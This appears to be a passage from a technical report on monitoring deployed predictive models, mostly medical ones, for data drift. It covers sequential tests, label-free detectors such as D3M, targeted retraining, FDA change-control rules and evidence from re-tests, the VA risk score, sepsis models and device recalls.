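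When outcomes do arrive, a cumulative-sum chart can detect a steady deterioration that would be hard to spot in any one week. The analyst picks a change worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds of death relative to the model's prediction. Each patient then gets a score of

y × ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

where p is the predicted probability, R is the multiple of the odds to be detected, and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. The chart shows the running total of the scores, which restarts from zero whenever it would become negative. An alarm goes off when the total passes a set limit.

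Suppose p is 20% for every patient and R is 2. Each death adds 0.51 to the total and each survival subtracts 0.18. While the predictions are right, the average change is −0.04 per patient, so the total stays near zero. If the odds of death double, a third of these patients die and the average change becomes +0.05. The total then passes a limit of 4 after roughly 80 patients. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. A second chart with R = 0.5 detects risks that have fallen below the predictions.

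The same charts can track a model's outputs when true outcomes are missing. They can then show that a tool has begun to report pneumonia twice as often, for example, but not whether the patients have pneumonia. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this with two commercial tools that read chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. They compared how often each tool reported a finding with the rate expected from patients' age and sex, and set the charts' limits by simulating 5,000 stable periods. The rates of most findings stayed stable. The results cover only one of the two hospital groups in the study, because the researchers tried to collect the other's data after its 30-day storage limit had passed.

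Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind the monitoring platform, also recorded how often staff accepted the tools' findings. Acceptance rose over three months at one of the two sites. The researchers suggest that staff were starting to defer to the software too much, but staff may instead have learned when to trust it. Acceptance is a risky proxy label because a model would appear to improve as its users stopped questioning it.

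Repeated checking creates a further problem. A hospital that runs an ordinary test every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly results are independent. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe one that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022:

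1. Before deployment, measure the model's error on labelled cases and add a margin for chance. This gives an upper limit U on the original error.
2. After deployment, keep a running average of the error on new labelled cases. Subtract a margin wide enough to hold at every date, which gives a lower limit L.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

The safeguard makes the test slow to raise an alarm. One standard margin for U is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the accepted chance that the true error is above U. With 1,000 cases and a δ of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the measured error was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the test raises an alarm only when L exceeds 18.9%. It would probably never raise one for a model whose error rose to 17%.

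The running average causes a second delay, because it includes all the weeks before the failure. If a model has an error of 10% for 100 weeks and then 30%, the average takes another 34 weeks to pass 15%, even without a margin for chance. A monitor that is good at avoiding false alarms over years of use may be poor at catching a sudden failure late in a model's life. A second test on recent data would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

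### Estimating performance without outcomes

A calibrated model's probabilities give an estimate of its accuracy. If a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gives its chosen answers an average probability of 85%, about 850 of them should be right. The estimate is reliable only if the model is calibrated on the new cases, and calibration deteriorated in Perth.

Other estimates assume a particular kind of shift. Lipton and colleagues, for example, use a model's outputs to estimate how common a disease has become under pure label shift. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, and it now flags 24% of all patients. If q is the share who are ill, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24, so q is 20% and two-thirds of the alarms are correct. But the model would also flag more patients if a new scanner made healthy lungs look cloudy, and the same calculation would then wrongly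 indicate that the disease had become more common.

Zhang and colleagues object that label-free methods usually need a great many cases and rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Checking them properly would require the labels that the methods are supposed to do without.

### D3M and disagreement between models

Another approach looks for new cases on which the training data don't settle the answer. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree about familiar cases, so if they start to disagree about new ones, there is less reason to trust any of them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

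1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over its scores, instead of one fixed set of scores. Random draws from it give many slightly different sets of predictions. The model's official predictions come from their average.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes repeated batches of familiar cases that were not used in training. For each batch, the software makes many random draws, calculates how often each one disagrees with the official predictions, and records the highest rate.
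3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement is among, say, the top 10% of those recorded in the second step.

After the second step, D3M no longer needs the training data. This is useful if a hospital is not allowed to keep old patients' records or send them to another site.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often D3M and two other methods detected each shift from 50 unlabelled cases. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data and further training during deployment.

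| New data | D3M | Detectron | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| A rebuilt test set of small photographs | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M usually performed slightly worse than Detectron but needed much less computation. The domain classifier worked very well on the heart data but was useless on the photographs, where the changes were too subtle for it to detect. D3M's results also varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points in its detection rate on the heart data.

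A good monitor should also avoid raising alarms when a model is still performing well. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later six-month period. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients of other ages to the test data, performance fell and all the methods detected the drop.

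The mathematical guarantees are narrower than the word "reliably" in the title suggests, because they cover only yes-or-no predictions and an idealised version of D3M that searches all the models that fit the training data well. The real version samples some of them. If no such model disagrees more with the deployed one on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks rapidly as the training set grows. If the highest rate of disagreement among these models rises enough, D3M will detect the rise given enough new cases. But performance can deteriorate without any rise in that rate, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M then detects the deterioration about as rarely as it raises false alarms.

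When the models disagree about new cases, the deployed model might still be right and the others wrong. The proof that links disagreement to error holds only if the disagreement is large compared with the shift in the inputs and p(y|x) hasn't changed.

### Why no label-free monitor can detect every concept shift

Detecting model failure without labels requires some assumption about p(y|x). Two hospitals could receive the same mix of patients and use the same model, with p(y|x) unchanged from the training data at the first but changed at the second, where the model is often wrong. A label-free monitor receives only inputs and predictions, which have the same distribution at both hospitals, so it cannot distinguish between them.

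Any rule for raising an alarm must therefore have the same chance of raising one at both hospitals. If the rule gives a false alarm 5% of the time at the first hospital, it detects the failure at the second 5% of the time. This holds for any algorithm and any number of unlabelled records. The earlier example of swapped labels for cats and dogs is an extreme case of the same problem.

Label-free monitors can still respond to a concept shift when the inputs change too. For example, a new treatment may change both who comes to a hospital and how they fare, and a monitor could detect the first change. But it would be detecting only the covariate shift, and its output wouldn't show how much of each shift had occurred.

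### Adding a few labels to many predictions

A hospital that can't label every case may be able to label a few each week. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, combines these with the unlabelled cases. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the monitor uses the real labels to correct for the second model's mistakes:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, by guessed labels + (error on labelled cases, by true labels − error on labelled cases, by guessed labels)

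Suppose the guessed labels imply that the deployed model is wrong about 12% of 1,500 unlabelled patients. Among 100 patients with true labels, the guessed labels imply an error of 14%, but the true error is 20%. The guessed labels understate the error by 6 percentage points in this group, so adding 6 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18%.

The correction removes the bias on average, however bad the second model is. The estimate becomes more precise if that model is good but gains little if it is poor, in which case the method can learn from past data to give the model's guesses less weight. The monitor then applies the same kind of sequential test as before, with the same limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Unlike D3M, it doesn't require p(y|x) to be unchanged.

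In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The table gives the approximate steps at which each method raised the alarm.

| | Classifying increasingly noisy images | Language model given harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passes the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm with labels and guesses | 760 | 500 |
| Alarm with labels only | 800 | 530 |

The guesses saved 30 to 40 steps, or roughly an eighth to a fifth of the delay. A purely label-free method never raised an alarm in the image test. The harder questions began at step 200, so even the better method took about 300 steps to respond. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer.

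The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. If doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who already look ill, the correction will be right for those patients but may be wrong for the rest. A hospital would therefore do better to establish the true diagnoses of 20 randomly chosen patients each week than to use the first 20 results to arrive.

### Finding which groups are affected, and why

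A model's average performance can hide a serious failure in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SHIFT to find such groups and the variables responsible. It needs labelled data from both the old setting and the new one.

The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has lost at least that much accuracy because of a covariate shift, and runs a separate test for concept shift. It divides the loss much like the method of Cai and colleagues, but within groups instead of on average. It uses one part of the data to find a suspicious group and another part to test it, because almost any dataset contains some group that looks bad by chance.

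If the first stage finds a problem, the second stage tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain it. It keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out. With a small dataset, these can include many wrong explanations, so the result is a list of possible causes to investigate.

Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved it from a university hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The most likely source of both covariate and concept shift was the number of past emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group. Retraining the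 model instead would have taken more work and left the faulty column in place.

In a second case, a model of public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska. SHIFT found that accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points for about half of the people in Louisiana, and that demographic variables could explain this drop. Updating the model only for that group, using only those variables, raised overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining the model for everybody raised overall AUROC to 0.730 and seemed to make the model much worse for one group, whose AUROC was 0.418 after full retraining and 0.664 after the targeted update. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so this is only modest evidence that a targeted update is better.

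### Recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw

An alarm doesn't determine what to do next. The table compares the main responses.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | An input has changed its meaning or units | Somebody has to find the fault |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are wrong | It can't improve the ranking |
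| Retrain | The link between inputs and outcome has changed | It needs many new labels and can harm some groups |
| Restrict use | The model fails for a group that staff can identify | That group loses any benefit |
| Withdraw | The harm is serious and nobody can repair it quickly | Whatever replaces the model may be worse |

Recalibration needs the fewest labels because it may involve estimating only one or two numbers. For example, EuroSCORE's predicted risks of death became nearly three times too high on average, but they still ranked patients about as well as before. Multiplying everyone's odds of death by about 0.35 would have roughly corrected the average, and a predicted risk of 20% would have become about 8%.

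Changing a model's alarm threshold is sometimes enough to correct a failure. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for breast screening that recalled three times as many women after a small software update to the mammography machines. The model hadn't changed, and the paper's remedy is to reset its threshold for the new software.

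Retraining can do more, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In Perth it nearly halved the error in bed forecasts, yet the forecasts still got worse over the six years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all the data since 2016, so data from after a recent change in patients or admissions made up only a small part of the training set. Retraining every three months worked no better than retraining every six.

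A hospital can also retrain a model when a monitor detects drift, instead of on fixed dates. In a 2025 study, Subasri and colleagues tested this on past records from seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts deaths among patients on general medical wards. Their monitor used no labels, and updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, a pandemic changes the inputs conspicuously, and a monitor without labels would not prompt retraining after a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

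Retraining can also make a neural network less accurate on cases it previously handled well. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) describe a model that outlines blood vessels at the back of the eye. It was trained on healthy eyes and made large errors on eyes with macular degeneration. Further training on newly labelled scans can correct these errors but may reduce accuracy on healthy eyes, so the developers have to test both. Ong and colleagues complain that medical researchers are rewarded for new models rather than maintenance, and that basic questions remain open, such as how many new scans retraining requires and how much decline should trigger it.

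Rotalinti and colleagues, whose review reports the views of an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, recommend basing the response to drift on its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic tool may justify suspending it at once, while a slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next routine update. They add that size alone is a poor guide, because a small rise in missed diagnoses can matter more than a large rise in false alarms.

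### Rules for changing a medical model

Retraining a medical model can create a legal problem because regulators approved the old version. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August.

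Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan has three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect representative data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria, monitor it in use and return to the old version if necessary. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including bias, individually and in combination.

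A manufacturer that follows an approved plan exactly can make the changes listed in it without a new application. A plan could cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. It could cover extending a tool that examines skin lesions to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but not turning the tool into a product for patients to use themselves. Most changes to the plan itself need a new application.

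These plans suit gradual drift better than unexpected events. A manufacturer can foresee that the patient population will age or that hospitals will buy new scanners, and can write a procedure for either. If an unexpected event requires a change outside the plan, the manufacturer will usually have to apply again, which delays an urgent change.

The guidance also leaves manufacturers to decide how to detect drift. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what measures and data people use to monitor AI devices, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. The agency was particularly interested in methods already in wide clinical use. It stressed that the request, which closed for comments on 1 December 2025, was neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy.

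Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that, as of October 2026, American and European rules still didn't specify which measures should trigger an update or a return to the old version, what level of performance is acceptable, or how to detect drift with statistical rigour. The European Union's AI Act lets manufacturers document some changes in advance, but the EU has no full equivalent of the American plans, and it is unclear which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment. Existing systems for reporting adverse events don't fill this gap, because a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event.

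Afdideh and colleagues propose AEGIS, a procedure for checking a model each time it is retrained. The software approves the new model, approves it with conditions, sends it to doctors for review or rejects it. Separately, it raises an alarm if the model already in use appears unsafe. The researchers tested AEGIS on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using thresholds they chose for illustration.

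AEGIS compares every new model with a fixed reference, which helps detect gradual decline. The first sepsis model found 72.3% of cases, and a later one found 70.2%. This was above the 66% minimum but more than the permitted 1.5 points below the reference, so the software sent the model for review. If AEGIS compared each version only with its predecessor, ten successive drops of 1.5 points could add up to 15 points without triggering a review.

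In another test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the new data. The retrained model's sensitivity fell to 42.8%, although its AUROC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model. AEGIS rejected the retrained model and raised an alarm about the old one, which was also failing on the corrupted data. A hospital in that position would have no safe version to use. AEGIS's drift score covers only covariate shift, so concept shift would have to be detected from labelled test results.

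Rotalinti and colleagues say that manufacturers are mainly responsible for monitoring, while regulators check that they do it. However, the outcomes needed to measure a model's errors are usually in hospitals' records. A manufacturer without access to those records can monitor only the model's inputs and outputs, even if it follows its monitoring plan.

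## How often deployed models fail for these reasons

Nobody knows what share of deployed models fail because of their data. The sometimes-quoted figure of 91% is the share of model-dataset pairings that degraded in Vela and colleagues' simulated deployments. The other evidence, nearly all from medicine, consists of re-tests of published models, studies of models in use, and official records such as recalls and hospital surveys. Their percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless. A published model may never reach a patient, and a manufacturer may recall a device for a fault unrelated to its training data.

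### Intensive-care models at new hospitals

One of the largest collections of re-tests covers models that warn intensive-care staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies that had built such a model from routine patient records. Only 84 (14.7%) externally validated the model at a hospital elsewhere. The share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% by 2023. A search for later papers re-testing the models published up to 2022 found no further external validations.

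Of the 84 studies, 82 reported AUROC. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospitals, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. The largest loss was 0.391 and the largest gain was 0.140. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. These percentages match 45 and 5 cases out of 91, so some studies probably counted more than once because they predicted several outcomes.

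If about half the cases lost more than 0.05 in AUROC, the median loss was about 0.05. The reported average is smaller, probably because Rockenschaub and colleagues calculated it with a method that accounts for chance variation and gives less weight to extreme results. Both losses are larger than they look because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a model that drops from 0.80 to 0.75 loses a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

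AUROC can also change little when a model stops being useful. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, and by that measure the predictions at the new hospital were worse than making none. The review's average covers only AUROC, so it would not show a calibration failure like EuroSCORE's.

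The gains need explaining too, since we wouldn't expect a model to work much better on patients at new hospitals than on patients like those in its training data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that the new hospitals had a different mix of patients, some of whom were easier to classify. They recommend comparing the model with one trained on the new hospital's own data, much as Iovine and colleagues did with data from later periods.

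### Which models get a second test, and on whose patients

The 84 re-tested models may be better than the other 488, because a team that plans to test its model at a second hospital has a reason to build one that will work there. Teams can also leave a poor result out of a paper or not publish at all. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in the results they collected, but nobody can rule it out from published results alone. They accept that models without external validation might lose more accuracy than the ones they studied.

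The re-tests also draw on a small number of patient collections. Seventy of the 84 studies used MIMIC or eICU, two American datasets that researchers can obtain fairly easily, and 36 used nothing else. MIMIC, whose patients all come from one hospital, appeared in 67 studies. The 84 studies are therefore far from independent, and they mostly show how well models transfer between a few sets of American patients. That is weak evidence about how a model would perform at a hospital in Germany or India. Only 14 studies used neither dataset, too few for the researchers to tell whether the loss depended on the source of the data.

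The choice of second hospital can change the verdict on a model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 intensive-care studies, of which 14 had external validation. One model in their review had an AUROC of 0.80 on its original data, 0.76 on one outside dataset and 0.68 on another. Its developers could have reported a loss of 0.04 or of 0.12, depending on which dataset they happened to have. (Some of these studies probably appear in both reviews, so the second adds examples more than independent evidence.)

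### No separate tests on later patients in kidney research

Every deployed model is used on patients from after its training period, yet researchers seldom test models on such patients. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, examined 169 studies published from 2021 to 2026 and found that none had carried out a distinct temporal validation.

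| Strongest test of the model | Studies |
|---|---|
| Independent outside dataset | 4 |
| Another region or institution | 17 |
| Held-out part of the same data | 12 |
| Later period | 0 |
| No clear held-out or external test | 136 |

Twenty-one of the 169 studies (12%) had some external validation, close to the 14.7% in intensive care. Each study appears in only one row, so a test at another hospital in a later year may have been counted as external rather than temporal. Suleiman and colleagues also searched only one publication database. Even so, the field's published scores provide almost no direct evidence of how long its models stay accurate.

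In 122 of the studies, the model recognised kidney disease that was already present when staff took the measurements. Only 46 clearly forecast a later event, such as the start of dialysis. Near-perfect scores were concentrated among the models that recognised existing disease, often on small public datasets that many teams had reused. Forecasting models tested on outside data generally scored lower, and the AUROC of one fell from 0.93 to 0.85 on that data. Suleiman and colleagues judged that 164 of the 169 evaluations had a high risk of bias.

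### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration runs a model called the Care Assessment Needs score on more than five million people. It estimates each veteran's chance of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days, then ranks everyone by risk. Staff use the ranking to plan care and measure its quality, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. The agency trained the version discussed here on records from 2016 and began using it in January 2019.

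In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the original formula to veterans' records for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had died or gone into hospital by the following March. The formula produced 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million people. The table uses their published rates for the top 10%.

| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Share of those veterans flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
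|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The researchers found no significant change on any measure from 2016 to 2018, before the pandemic. The share of correct flags fell by 1.4 percentage points from 2019 to 2020. Over the whole period from 2016 to 2020, it fell by 4 points, and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. The researchers estimate that this rise added 18,288 false alarms in the last year, about 4% of that year's total of roughly 470,000.

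AUROC was stable, and overall accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, so neither measure revealed the problem. Calibration worsened, however, among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, for whom the estimates matter most.

The largest yearly drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, was between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. It falls in the gap between the two shorter periods, so only the five-year comparison includes it.

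### Why the veterans' score raised more false alarms

Almost all of the five-year decline follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The score always flags 100 of every 1,000 veterans. In 2016, about 38 of the 1,000 died or went into hospital, and the score had flagged 18 of them. In 2020, only about 30 did, and the score had flagged 14 of them. It flagged about the same share of these veterans in both years, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 18% to 14%.

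Kolla and colleagues also checked whether changes in the model's inputs caused the drift. They compared how common each input value was at the start and end of each period, and found pronounced shifts in 19 of them. These included clinic visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and blood tests, and most of the change came between 2019 and 2020. They then retrained the model on the 2016 records without those inputs, first dropping all of them and then one type at a time, but this did not reduce the drift on any measure.

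The researchers nevertheless describe these inputs as significant contributors to the drift, but their experiment gives that claim little support. The change in the outcome's frequency accounts for nearly all of the drift. The researchers also describe retraining the model on records from 2018 and 2019 with all its inputs, but the main article gives no result for this. Newer records might have improved the calibration. The score would still have flagged one veteran in ten, so retraining could have raised the share of flags that were correct only by improving how the model ranked veterans.

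The pandemic kept many people out of hospital, which helps explain why the outcome was rare in early 2021. It explains the previous year's drop less well. The outcome was already a fifth less common in the 90 days after the December 2019 scores than it had been a year earlier, but the pandemic overlapped with only the last few weeks of that period, which ended in March 2020. Kolla and colleagues note that better data and new diagnostic criteria can also change how often an outcome appears in the records.

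A feedback loop seems an unlikely explanation, although the agency began using this version of the score in January 2019. If staff had given flagged veterans better care and kept them out of hospital, more of the flags would have looked wrong, but the number of veterans with the outcome would also have fallen more among those flagged. Instead, between the 2018 and 2019 scores, it fell by about 24% among unflagged veterans and 15% among flagged ones. The researchers didn't measure concept shift, so they can't rule it out as a further cause.

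The rise in false alarms affected a measure of the quality of care. Several offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. That share was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, so a manager would have seen almost no change. Yet among the high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of these veterans may have needed palliative care anyway, so their visits weren't necessarily wasted.

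This is a rare study of a model that a large organisation relies on, but only the scores from 2019 and 2020 date from after the model was introduced, and the researchers reconstructed the earlier ones. The study also covers only one model in one health system, so it can't show how many other models would have the same pattern.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed medical model involves one that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It is sold by Epic, whose electronic health records system was used by about 52% of US hospitals in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). In an independent evaluation published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below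 the advertised performance.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* presents this case as an example of what can happen when developers test a model on one population and hospitals use it on another. That is plausible, but an AUROC can't establish the cause. Rockenschaub and colleagues contrast sepsis with death, which hospitals record reliably. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so two teams can label different patients as septic. A low score at a new hospital might reflect different patients, a different definition of sepsis, or an original test that overstated the model's performance. To separate these explanations, someone would have to apply both definitions to both sets of patients.

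Kolla and colleagues cite a study of 24 US hospitals in which a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts early in the pandemic, and they think this probably disrupted care. The extra alerts might have been appropriate if more patients were seriously ill, so the increase alone does not show that the model had become less accurate.

### Measured failures outside medicine

Published results from live use are harder to find in other fields. Amsterdam's welfare pilot is one of the clearer cases because it ran on live applications, but nobody has established how much of its failure came from the training data. The error rates for British police facial recognition come from a test on volunteers, not from real investigations.

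A bank can compare its model's predictions with later repayments, at least for the customers it accepted. But it has little commercial reason to publish a bad result, and publishing a good one might help competitors. The shortage of published failures in lending is therefore only weak evidence that lending models work well.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Official records cover many more products than individual evaluations do, but they contain less information about causes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues) matched 950 AI devices cleared for sale in the United States with recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, an average of three times each, for a total of 182 recall events.

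The 6.3% understates the long-run risk, because many of the devices were new and had had little time to be recalled. Adjusting for this, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recall events |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
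| Biochemical hazard | 13 |
| Changes after the device went on sale | 2 |

Faults that lead to recalls are rarely attributed to training data, and none of these five categories corresponds to it. A diagnostic error could come from a model trained on too few patients of a particular kind, but also from a broken sensor or a programming mistake. We therefore can't tell how many of the 109 were failures of training data.

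About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This is slight evidence for faults present from the start rather than slow drift, which would seldom do enough damage that quickly. One such fault is a mismatch between the patients in the training data and the patients the device is used on.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. This fits the idea that testing on patients catches problems early. But companies that tested their devices may have been more careful in other ways, so the result doesn't show how many recalls better testing would have prevented.

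Recall counts also omit failures that a company fixes without a recall. Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if the record called them recalls, so their figures would not include a case where a manufacturer noticed falling accuracy and retrained its model in a routine update.

### Why accident reports miss gradual drift

American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, drawn from a dataset covering 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports.

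A report describes what happened to one patient, so it can't show drift, which appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly miscalibrated. But no single healthy patient's case proves this, and a doctor who sees only a few of these patients has no reason to file a report.

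The forms also have no place to record the problem. Covariate shift, concept shift and poor performance for one ethnic group do not count as adverse events. A tool can become useless without anyone reporting it, because doctors who stop trusting it may just ignore it. Babic and colleagues compare this underreporting with the gap between arrests and crimes.

The reports that do exist are often incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, so nobody could use the undated ones to check whether a device's errors were becoming more common. Some described mistakes by users, such as a customer using expired test strips. Both reports classified as deaths said the death was unrelated to the device.

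Even with perfect reports, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times people used each device. A hundred reports about a device used ten million times would be less worrying than ten reports about a device used a thousand times. A manufacturer may also have many reports because it is unusually conscientious about filing them.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to the training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. These reports would reveal only the changes that manufacturers know about, so a manufacturer that doesn't monitor its device could truthfully report that it knows of none.

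### How many hospitals test their own models

Hospitals could find many of these failures themselves by comparing a model's predictions with what happened to their own patients. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, about 1,700 used predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports. The survey also counted conventional statistical scores as predictive models.

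Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of hospitals tested models for accuracy in 2024 and 74% tested them for bias. These figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, so they can't be compared directly with the much lower figures for the earlier year. The table shows figures for both years under both definitions.

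| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The 61% and 44% from the first analysis almost match the 2023 figures for all or most models, so they very probably use that definition. On a consistent definition, testing for accuracy rose by 8 points in a year, rather than the 21 points suggested by comparing 61% with 82%. The share of hospitals that tested at least one model hardly changed.

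Even the 8 points are uncertain. Everson and colleagues analysed the same 2024 survey but also included hospitals whose models were not part of their electronic records. In this larger group, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias. About half of the invited hospitals didn't respond each year, and Chang and colleagues could adjust only for characteristics such as size and location. If hospitals that test their models are more likely to respond, the true figures are lower.

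Testing is less common at hospitals where outside models may be less suitable. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in larger groups had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figure for independent hospitals had been 44% the year before, so they did not share in the improvement. Paige Nong, who led the first analysis, warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy ready-made products that may not suit their patients, while richer ones can design and test their own.

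A hospital may also test a model only before putting it into use. In the 2024 survey, 58% of hospitals said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and 18% didn't know whether anyone did.

### Why nobody can calculate an overall failure rate

Calculating a failure rate would require a complete list of deployed models, and none exists. The American register of AI devices covers products cleared for medical use, so it leaves out models for lending, hiring and welfare. Published studies include many models that were never deployed and miss some that companies and hospitals use.

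It also isn't obvious what to count as one model. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their electronic records. If a sepsis model from one such company works badly at 100 hospitals and well at 50, it could count as one failure, as 100, or as none if its average performance is acceptable. Counting patients would give another answer.

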